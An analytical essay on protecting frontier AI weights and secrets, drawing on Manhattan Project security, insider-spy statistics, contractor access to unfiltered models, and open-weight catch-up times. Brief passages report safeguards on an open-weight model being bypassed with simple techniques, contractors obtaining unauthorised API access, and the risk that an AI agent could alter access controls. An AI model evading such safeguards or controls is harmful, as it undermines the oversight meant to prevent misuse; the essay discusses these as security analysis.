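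## Can companies control their people as wartime states did?

Nobody has built a sealed device that can hold a frontier model, so some of a developer's staff can access the weights in readable form. The developer has to trust those people, watch them, or both. The Manhattan Project also had to trust or watch its workers, but the US government had powers over them that no company has.

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, an average of 20 percent of construction workers left each month, and three resigned for every one dismissed. By the end of 1946 the project had made about 610,000 hires, and more than 560,000 people had left. Wartime secrecy therefore did not depend on keeping workers in their jobs, and most of those who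 left knew very little.

### Fences, badges and censors

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentation "the very heart of security". *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history from the National Counterintelligence Center, describes how extensively he applied it. His staff divided the factories' blueprints so that nobody could learn much from any one part. Workers at one uranium plant got a plausible but false explanation of what they were making. In June 1943 Groves met the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories, and they agreed in detail which facts the two laboratories could exchange and named the people who could exchange them.

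Los Alamos had fences, guards and mail censorship, but in March 1944 the site's commander wrote that many of the staff went into town for shopping and weekends. AI Frontiers therefore exaggerates when it says that they could not communicate with the outside world at all. The commander's letter was prompted by a newspaper article, which Wellerstein (2013) reprints in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*. A Cleveland columnist on holiday in New Mexico had heard about a "mystery city" and published its name, the name of its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and local rumours of huge explosions. General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, stopped other publications from following up the story. He also considered having the columnist drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that the man was in his sixties.

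Wartime press censorship was voluntary. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of related subjects, and the Manhattan Project's censors eventually checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. Most editors cooperated because the country was at war. An AI developer could not expect the same cooperation from today's press.

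Security officers also investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943, and took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* quotes these figures from the project's internal history. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In one case, investigators traced sermons in the South about the energy in uranium 235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

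Employees who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning that the government could prosecute them under the Espionage Act. But according to the history, people kept quiet largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. Secrecy at Bletchley Park relied on similar feelings.

Compartmentation was loosest among the scientists at Los Alamos. Badge colour showed what a person was allowed to know, and white badges gave the widest access. Bernstein notes in *Secrets*, a review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, that Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium for everyone with a white badge. The colloquium helped the physicists solve problems that spanned groups, but it also let a spy among them learn about much more than his own work.

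Many scientists wanted the rules looser still. Leo Szilard, who had campaigned for secrecy in 1939, told Congress after the war that compartmentation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months because nobody had put together facts that different groups held. Groves thought compartmentation made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. There is no way to test who was right, but the security policy did help drive people away. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, left Los Alamos after a month, partly because he found the policy so depressing.

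### The spies nobody suspected

The Manhattan Project's investigators caught some spies. In early 1943 they and the FBI discovered that Communist employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing information to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the army drafted those it could and put them in jobs where it could watch them. In 1944 the FBI found a Soviet agent collecting technical information from staff at the Chicago laboratory. The army called up one of these staff, a reserve officer, and posted him to northern Canada. Security officers found secret papers in his baggage, confiscated them and had him transferred to the Pacific. A company can dismiss a suspect but can't draft him, so he can start work for a competitor the next week.

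The internal history praised this work, mentioning an agent who had worked as a hotel clerk for over two years, and claimed that prompt action had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". FAS's *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* dates that claim to 1944, but a New York Times report reproduced in Batvinis's *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) dates it to December 1945. According to the Los Alamos Daily Post, Groves commissioned the history in late 1944, which may explain the difference. The later date would make the mistake worse, because a Soviet cipher clerk had defected in Canada in September 1945 with evidence of atomic spying.

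The claim was wrong on either date. At least four people at Los Alamos were spying for the Soviet Union, and project investigators knew of none of them before the war ended.

Klaus Fuchs was a Communist who had fled Germany after the Nazis took power. He began passing secrets while working on the British bomb programme, then came to America with the British mission. In his confession he described dividing his mind in two, so that one part could be friends with his colleagues while the other spied on them. He later accepted Soviet money, but said he did so to prove his loyalty.

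Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist who had graduated from Harvard at 18, offered his services to the Soviets in New York in 1944. He told them that no country except the Soviet Union could be trusted with the atomic bomb, and that it should not have to face blackmail at a peace conference. David Greenglass, an army sergeant, spied with his sister's husband, Julius Rosenberg. The fourth spy was Oscar Seborer, an engineer. Ideology and family loyalty seem to have motivated these men far more than money, so searching their bank accounts would not have revealed much.

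Scarce talent helps explain why the Manhattan Project employed people who posed security risks. Groves wanted the bomb quickly, and his policy was to weigh the risk of employing someone against what that person could contribute. Oppenheimer was the best-known case. He had given money to Communist causes, and his wife and brother had been party members. In June 1943 an army counterintelligence officer suggested that Groves replace him or train a successor, although the officer preferred to warn Oppenheimer and watch him closely. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance "without delay" because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project".

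Groves was probably right about Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory well and whom historians do not generally consider a spy. But a policy of accepting risk for the sake of talent will sometimes admit the wrong person. In Fuchs's case, the Americans also relied on British vetting.

Groves told Congress after the war that his security staff had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal people. He particularly wanted to keep the Manhattan Project's huge budget from Congress. The FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies but distrusted each other. Officials knew that the Soviets were spying at Berkeley and Chicago, but they had designed the security system for a war against Germany, which seems to have had no spies inside the project.

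### Why catching spies proved so little

The officials had evidence for their confidence. They had investigated about 100 suspected cases of espionage and broken up the rings they found. (The New York Times called these cases "confirmed", which is stronger than the history's wording.) But the officials did not know how many spies they had missed.

Suppose that investigators have caught k spies and that any spy has a chance d of being caught. The number they have missed is then about

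k(1 − d) ÷ d

If investigators have caught ten spies, they have probably missed one if their chance of detecting each spy is 90 percent, and 90 if it is 10 percent. The number of arrests therefore cannot show whether a secret is safe. The chance of detection also varied from place to place. It was fairly high for people at Berkeley who met Communists already under FBI surveillance, and close to zero for Fuchs.

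In 1949 American and British codebreakers outside the project identified Fuchs from Soviet telegrams. The telegrams also exposed Hall, but he refused to confess, and the US government never charged him because it did not want to reveal in court that it was reading Soviet messages. The threat of prosecution is weaker when using the evidence would give away another secret.

An AI developer can at least try to measure d, the share of theft attempts it detects. It could ask a trusted team to act as disloyal employees and try to copy a harmless file that looks like the weights. If security staff notice 15 of 20 attempts, d is about 75 percent for thieves who behave like the testers. A foreign service may be more patient and skilled, so the real figure could be much lower. Even so, a test in which staff noticed only five of the 20 attempts would be more informative than a record with no known thefts.

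### What can an employer ask?

American employers can require confidentiality agreements, monitor company computers and check an applicant's background. But a 1988 law bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants. Other laws limit when they can reject applicants over national origin or citizenship, although a government contract or regulation can sometimes require them to hire citizens. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not generally enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

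A company also has to rely on the state to punish theft. Under the Economic Espionage Act, stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. That threat did not stop Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. Prosecutors said he spent about a year copying confidential files on Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He also had a colleague scan his badge at the office while he was in China. He had already taken the files by the time the government arrested him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

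Money may tempt AI employees more than it tempted the atomic spies, because rivals can pay a great deal and the penalties are lighter than those for atomic espionage, which included execution. Some employees might act out of loyalty to another country or a belief that software should be open to everyone. A foreign state could also threaten employees' relatives who still live there. These motives are harder to spot than membership of a Communist organisation.

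Rejecting everyone with foreign ties would deprive companies of a lot of talent. AI Frontiers cites a measure by which nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, though it is based on where they took their first degrees and is not a count of American developers' staff. Such a rule would also be a poor filter. The spies Hall and Greenglass were both born in New York. In the 1950s the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, over allegations of disloyalty that it never proved, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

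Employees who move between companies threaten algorithmic insights much more than weights. Groves could tolerate high turnover because a carpenter who left Hanford knew little worth telling, but a researcher who leaves an AI developer may remember several of its best ideas.

### Fifty thousand contractors

Many people who use a developer's models do not work for it. Data-labelling companies, for example, hire people to write prompts and rate a model's answers, and the developer uses these prompts and ratings in training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the disclosures about such workers in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

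After an outsider alerted Anthropic to a problem in April 2026, the company confirmed that a few contractors at labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected organisations. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

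The contractors did not take the weights, reach customers' data or break into Anthropic's core networks. The damage was limited because they could use the model but not access its file, so cancelling the key ended their access. But Anthropic learned of the problem from a tip, not from its own monitoring, so d seems to have been low for this kind of misuse. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* describes access through a vendor's system that may have been the same incident.

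The same risk report disclosed a separate, larger failure. For eleven months, roughly 50,000 people working through Anthropic's human feedback platforms could use models without the biological filters, because a setting intended for internal staff had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, and Anthropic admitted that many vendors' checks would not have stopped even a weak attacker. It thought that someone with hostile aims could probably have got one of these jobs. A search of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse.

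Anthropic said that discovering a flaw that had gone unnoticed for eleven months made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it did not know about. The Manhattan Project's historians drew the opposite conclusion from the cases they had found. Anthropic's reasoning is sounder, because checks that missed one flaw for that long may have missed others.

Cloud companies are another source of insiders whom a developer did not hire. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own or manage many of the machines that hold AI models' weights, and the developer cannot interview their technicians. Technical barriers can reduce the need to trust them. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can log in and read a customer's data, and NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the design and found no gaps. This design protects against a curious or bribed administrator better than any background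 check could. It offers less protection against a technician who can attach equipment to the hardware, as the TEE.fail researchers did with other companies' systems.

### Do states keep secrets better than firms?

A state can imprison people for leaking, tap their telephones and investigate them for months before they start work. It also has a stronger reason to spend on security. If a foreign service steals a model, the developer bears only part of the harm and the country bears the rest, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little. Security is also an easy budget to cut because nobody sees the thefts it prevents.

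Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was an early and influential advocate of state-grade security for AI. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that thousands of people at the leading developers could learn the companies' most important secrets, with almost no background checks or compartmentation. He had worked at one of these companies but gave little evidence about the others.

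He wanted data centres with no outside connection and security like that of a military base. All research staff would work in a SCIF, a sealed facility for handling top-secret information. They would need security clearances and would face constant monitoring, regular integrity tests and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". Several people would have to approve any code before it could run. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights of a highly advanced model even if a private company made every effort to protect them. The expert thought getting the risk below 10 percent would more or less require a government project.

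The government's record is a reason to doubt that estimate. The atomic spies worked at a military laboratory in wartime. Aschenbrenner himself mentions the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government, so a foreign power already had a list of people to approach from the vetting system he wanted to extend. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge number of secret documents from the NSA. The agency tightened its rules, but in August 2016 the FBI arrested another NSA contractor, Harold Martin, who had been taking secret material home for about twenty years. Prosecutors said they had seized about 50 terabytes of data, 50 times the size of a one-terabyte model.

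These failures do not show that companies do better. States attract stronger spies than most companies do, and a company that keeps a secret may never tell anyone. Aschenbrenner mentions trading firms that stay profitable even though their staff could destroy the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor. Private employers can therefore keep valuable ideas from rivals, but probably few of these firms have had to resist a determined foreign intelligence service. A government seems better placed to vet and punish people, but it has no general advantage in noticing what its own staff do on their computers.

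### A small group with strict rules

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, does not think SL5 means shutting a whole company inside a secure facility. He told AI Frontiers that most work at a developer does not require permission to read a frontier model's full weights directly. Researchers can send the model questions, run approved experiments or test ideas on smaller models. The strictest rules could apply only to the small groups that work directly on the most sensitive parts.

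The rules would still be severe for those people. A government background check can take months or years, and may include interviews with friends and relatives, a review of the person's finances and sometimes a lie detector test. Staff in a SCIF cannot bring in phones, USB drives or fitness trackers. Nevo accepted that most people would dislike working in such isolation.

After Snowden, the NSA began to require two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data. Anne Neuberger, then its chief risk officer, described "extensive monitoring for anomalous activity", and the agency added independent audits. Two-person approval is particularly useful when few people have access, as some simple arithmetic shows. The four known spies at Los Alamos were among a technical staff of about 3,000, or a little over one in a thousand. Suppose that one in a thousand of a developer's staff would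 steal for a foreign state, and that each decides independently. With n people, the chance that at least one is willing is

1 − 0.999^n

If copying the weights takes two people, at least two of them have to be willing.

| People with access | Chance of a willing thief, if one person can copy the weights | Chance of two willing thieves, if copying takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% |

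The last figure is too optimistic. Spies recruit friends and relatives, as Greenglass's family did, so two people's willingness to spy is not independent. A busy colleague may approve a request without reading it, and a hacker can steal the second person's login. An administrator who can change the approval software may not need a second person. But restricting access and requiring two approvals would each help a great deal even if the real risks were several times higher than estimated.

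Aschenbrenner and Nevo disagree partly because they focus on protecting different things. Nevo was discussing weights, while Aschenbrenner worried at least as much about algorithmic insights, which researchers need for their daily work and can carry in their heads. But Aschenbrenner thought that probably only dozens of people at a company needed the key details of any one breakthrough. That supports strict rules for a few groups better than his proposal to put every researcher in a SCIF.

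A short list of people with access to the weights can also be misleading if software acts for them. According to The Next Web, Claude now writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems. An engineer may not have permission to read the weights, but an AI agent with broad access could change the programs that control who does. Developers therefore need to limit and record the actions of agents as well as employees.

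Anthropic plans to monitor its people through an "eyes on everything" system, according to a promise quoted by thezvi. The system would collect records of all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or AI models. The company also plans ambitious research projects on resisting the best-equipped attackers. It intends to finish both by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research, but thezvi judged in August 2026 that it was not close to completing its plans. Anthropic already required two people to approve access to weights, but its security standard still did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders.

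### What would government involvement cost?

The government could help without taking control. It could vet the few dozen people with direct access to weights, warn companies about particular spies and have the NSA test their defences. It could also require every frontier developer to meet a security level. Aschenbrenner argued that a company will not accept a 10 percent slowdown for the sake of security on its own, because competitors would overtake it. He thought the country would gain if every company accepted the slowdown, because progress at 90 percent of the original speed is better than progress that a rival steals immediately.

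His comparison assumes that strict security stops nearly all theft and that without it nearly everything leaks. Let a be the share of a developer's advances that leak without strict security, b the share that leak with it, and s the slowdown. Strict security leaves the country with more progress that rivals do not have if

(1 − s)(1 − b) > 1 − a

If restrictions slow progress by 10 percent, cutting leaks from 80 to 20 percent raises exclusive progress from 20 to 72 percent of the original rate, but cutting leaks from 30 to 25 percent lowers exclusive progress from 70 to 67.5 percent. A rule that slows progress but barely reduces leaks is worse than no rule, so a government should test which restrictions work before applying all of them to everyone.

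The slowdown could also exceed 10 percent if good researchers leave. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. A legal requirement on the largest developers would prevent that only if it also covered the startup or restricted the engineers' right to leave. Even in wartime, the United States let most Manhattan Project workers resign, and some did.

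Secrecy laws would also limit what employees can tell the public. If the government classified a frontier model, an employee who told a journalist that it was too dangerous to release might be committing a crime. Hall and Fuchs thought their consciences justified spying, and an employee who has no lawful way to report a danger may be more tempted to reason as they did. A developer or government that tightens secrecy should therefore give staff an independent office where they can raise such concerns.

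Elected representatives could also lose oversight. In 1944 officials told seven leaders of Congress about the atomic bomb to get their help in funding it, and most other members voted for the money without knowing its purpose. When Representative Albert Engel asked about rumours of waste in February 1945, the secretary of war and a colleague persuaded him not to object on the floor of the House. A secret government AI project could escape scrutiny in the same way, although it might affect far more of civilian life than the bomb project.

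A duty to report stolen weights would restrict employees much less than wartime-style controls. California already requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", but its law counts the theft of weights as one only if it results in death or injury. In a policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed a definition that covers any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, even if no one has been harmed. Such a rule would make it illegal for a company to hide a known theft from the authorities, but it would not reveal thefts the company had failed to notice. Regulators would therefore also need the results of staged thefts to judge how reliably a lack of reports indicates a lack of thefts.

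## How long does the secret have to last?

A defence that fails after two years is good enough if the secret only matters for one year. People who cite the old successes usually say how long each secret lasted, but a developer needs to know how long it had to last. In the cases described so far, these periods sometimes differed greatly.

| Secret, and the adversary | How long it held | How long it needed to hold |
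|---|---|---|
| Ultra, from Germany | About 34 years (1940 to 1974) | About 5 years, until Germany surrendered |
| Proximity fuze, from Germany | 28 months, from first combat use to the surrender | The same 28 months |
| Plutonium bomb design, from the Soviet Union | About a year (1944 to 1945) | As long as the United States wanted a monopoly |
| How to build stealth aircraft, from the Soviet Union | At least 15 years (1976 to 1991) | Decades, because the aircraft serve that long |
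| Cocks's encryption method, from the public | About 24 years, as a GCHQ discovery | Under 4 years, until outsiders published the idea |
| First DNS root key, from everyone | 8 years (2010 to 2018) | The same 8 years, until ICANN replaced it |

Ultra stayed secret from the public for 34 years, but only the first five years of secrecy could affect the war with Germany. The Soviet Union had learned of Ultra before that war ended.

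Ultra and the fuze had to stay secret until the war ended, though nobody knew in advance when that would be. How long model weights must stay secret depends mostly on competitors, because stealing a model brings little further advantage once a thief could get an equally good one legally.

### How soon can anyone download an equal?

Open-weight models give the simplest estimate of that deadline. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long before each major open-weight model's release a closed model on public sale had first matched its score on an index of many tests. The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before Raschka did the calculation.

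For theft, the more useful number from the same analysis is the 64 days that Fable 5.1 was on sale without an open-weight equal, from when it reached that score until Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. During the other 29 days, anyone could download an equal model. Other open-weight releases took longer to match a closed model: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026. The newest closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368, and no open-weight model had matched it by 3 December.

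How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the ability being tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at four months across many tests in the first part of 2026, but at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. The best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, it matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

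Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar range in July for an older model, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks that each tested one skill. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the delay had been six to ten months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the delay had stayed roughly the same since July. Kimi's weights appeared about five months after Mythos 5, although neither model completed the hardest of the new simulations.

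Some of these figures may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compared results on 17 benchmarks, found that they lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. An intelligence service would want a model for unfamiliar work, so the longer figure may be closer to the lag it would experience.

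The delay may be shorter, at least for China. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but didn't release its weights until November, so the Chinese government could probably have had the weights before the rest of the world. Distillation may be part of the reason the delay is so short, and if developers learned to prevent distillation, stolen weights would stay valuable for longer.

### A stolen model gets expensive to run

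The same ability also gets cheaper to buy. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

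The cost of using an AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new. It drops by 66 percent a quarter at first, or about 75-fold over a year at that rate, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. Better software and newer chips make a stolen model cheaper to run too, but not as fast, because the thief still has to run the same large model while everyone else moves to smaller ones that do equally well. After a year the thief could be paying many times the going rate for the same results.

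The thief's disadvantage is probably smaller than 75-fold, because Roodman and Bye measured what customers pay. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability, and a thief who runs the weights doesn't pay it. A reader of their article added that AI companies lose money, so investors may be funding some of the price drop. Even so, a state would have little reason to keep running a two-year-old stolen model for ordinary work.

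### What does an early theft gain?

Let L be the developer's lead, meaning the number of months after training until the thief could get an equal model without stealing. If the theft happens t months after training, the thief gains

L − t

months. If rivals will match the model in three months, a theft after one month gains two. If the lead is eighteen months, the same theft gains seventeen. Defences that delayed the thief by another two months would wipe out the whole gain in the first case, but only about an eighth of it in the second.

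A short lead also leaves less time for a theft to happen. Suppose that thefts occur at a constant average rate of s a year, as in the earlier formula for keeping a secret exclusive, and that only the first one counts. With L in years, the thief's average gain, counting no theft as zero, is

L − (1 − e^(−sL)) ÷ s

The table uses s = 0.5, a made-up figure that gives roughly a 39 percent chance of theft in any year.

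| Lead | Gain from a theft after one month | Chance of no theft during the lead | Thief's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 88% | 5 days |
| 6 months | 5 months | 78% | 3 weeks |
| 18 months | 17 months | 47% | 5 months |

When the risk of theft is low, the thief's average gain is close to sL²/2, so doubling the lead roughly quadruples the gain, because the thief has both more chances to succeed and more time to benefit. Security that is hopeless for a five-year secret can therefore be quite good for a three-month one. At the same rate of theft, Ultra would have had only about an 8 percent chance of lasting through the war.

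The example oversimplifies by treating every month as equally valuable and ignoring the time a thief needs to get the model running. It also assumes a single theft. A thief who stays inside the developer's network can take each new model as it appears, and would remain one month behind instead of three for as long as the access lasted. Finally, the example counts only the time when the thief has a better model than it could otherwise get. Whatever the thief makes with the model in that time, such as a list of software flaws or data for training another model, remains after the lead ends.

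### The case for worrying less

Banerjee thinks another state might pay more than $100 million for a stolen frontier model, but doubts it would get much for its money. Banerjee argues that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the state could save the money and wait for a comparable open model.

RAND had written that protecting frontier models would become more important as they became more capable. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, Alec Muffett replied that protecting them would become less important, and compared model weights with the source code of Unix.

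Unix, a leading operating system, belonged to AT&T. Universities needed its source code for research, so AT&T and other vendors supplied it under strict legal conditions. People largely ignored the conditions and passed copies around. Having a copy brought influence. This went on from about 1975 to 1995, when Linux, a free system that anyone could read and change, became a credible replacement. Most commercial versions of Unix then died out. Muffett concludes that a company stays ahead by sharing its work and improving it faster than anyone else, and that those who rely on regulation to protect their lead will lose it. He points out that hobbyists were running an AI model with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers less than two years after the first big leak of a company's model.

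The Unix story supports part of this. Linux did not need stolen code to overtake Unix, so tighter security at AT&T would not have saved its Unix business. But Linux took about twenty years to replace Unix, and the Unix source code was worth having during that time. Volunteers could also write much of an operating system in their spare time, whereas somebody has to pay for the computing that trains a frontier model. The supply of open-weight rivals depends on a few companies continuing to pay for training and release the weights for free.

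Muffett also lists attempts to control the spread of cryptography as a parallel, but doesn't develop the argument. GCHQ's experience with public-key cryptography fits that parallel fairly well. Muffett's main concern, however, is who leads an industry. A company can lose its commercial lead without harming the public, whereas the theft of a model that is good at hacking can hurt people who never bought it.

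Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, accepts several of Muffett's premises. In early 2025, he wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main type of AI model. He added that security slows research and that trying to protect most algorithmic secrets would probably not be worth it.

Brundage still rejects the conclusion that weights aren't worth protecting. Its supporters pointed to DeepSeek, which had apparently reproduced an OpenAI reasoning model for a few million dollars. He replied that the full cost was much higher and that OpenAI's next models would be further ahead. He expects that some weights will always be worth guarding, perhaps because they cost billions of dollars or because the developer trained them on very sensitive data. The technology to protect them takes time to develop,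 so a country has to start before it knows which models will need it.

Brundage's goal is to make stealing weights cost much more than recreating them. This test is useful because it doesn't require perfect security, but it is hard to meet when the lead is long and recreating the model costs billions. When the lead is three months, a patient state can wait and get an equally capable open model for free, so the only reason to accept the expense and risk of a theft is to have the model three months sooner. The state might prefer to save its best way into a developer's network for a more important model, since Banerjee notes that the developer would probably tighten security after a theft.

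### Do dangerous abilities expire?

A model that is no longer the best can still do harm. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and their colleagues tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to identify the flaws they repaired and build attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read a user's files and steal saved passwords.

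GLM-5.3 was months behind the best closed models at the time, but its abilities could still do harm, and anyone could download it. Once an open-weight model has such abilities, a stolen model that is no better adds little to the danger. A theft does the most damage earlier, when the thief has the abilities and most defenders have not prepared for them.

AISI calls the delay before open-weight models catch up "preparation time" for defenders. Anthropic tried to use it by giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026. Between then and August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, defenders with access found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). A state that had stolen the model in its first week could have spent those months looking for the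 same flaws. A theft can therefore take away much of the defenders' head start even if it gains the thief only a few months.

Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from the comparison, but a US government assessment also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

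Much less is known about other dangers, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. If open-weight developers filter dangerous biology out of their training data and a closed developer does not, weights stolen from the closed developer could remain unusually dangerous long after open models match them on ordinary tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a thief would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to release models safely.

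### Could a few months be worth more than they seem?

A stolen model might speed up the thief's own research, and that benefit would outlast the model. In the earlier example, a model that made thinking and coding five times faster sped up a whole project by a factor of 1.7. At that speed, a thief would do 3.4 months of research in two months, a lasting gain of 1.4 months. But if the thief's own model already sped up research by a factor of 1.5, the stolen one would add only 0.4 months. This objection rests mainly on forecasts. AI already does much of the coding at leading developers, but the fivefold figure is Banerjee's hypothetical, and nobody has measured how much a stolen model would help a rival with fewer chips.

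The true lead may also be longer than the public figures. Raschka starts counting when a closed model goes on sale and notes that developers may have reached the same score earlier with private models. If a developer used a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight equal appeared two months after the release, the lead would be six months rather than two. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic has confirmed that it uses an unreleased model, and Axios has reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger ones. The size of the effect is unknown, partly because rivals may also have better models than they release.

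A bigger uncertainty is whether AI will greatly speed up AI research. The average delay of four months that Epoch AI found corresponded to 8 points on its index of AI abilities, or about 2 points a month. If progress became five times faster and the delay stayed at four months, the gap would grow to 40 points, and a thief who closed it would gain much more. But if the followers sped up just as much, they would cover the original 8 points in less than a month. The leaders would increase their lead only if they benefited more from their models than the followers did from theirs, perhaps because they had more chips.

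Measurements so far don't show the leading developers pulling away. Epoch AI estimated that others took about three months on average to match their models in October 2025, and four months the following spring, while AISI found that the delay had shortened for hacking ability. These figures cover only models that developers chose to release, so they can't rule out a growing lead inside the companies, but they are evidence against assuming that a long lead is normal today.

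A developer has to choose its defences before it knows how long its lead will be. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 percent chance of a three-month lead and a 10 percent chance of an eighteen-month lead. At the theft rate used in the table, the eighteen-month lead accounts for about three-quarters of the thief's average gain. The strongest protection should therefore go to the models most likely to have long leads, which may well be the ones a developer has decided not to release.
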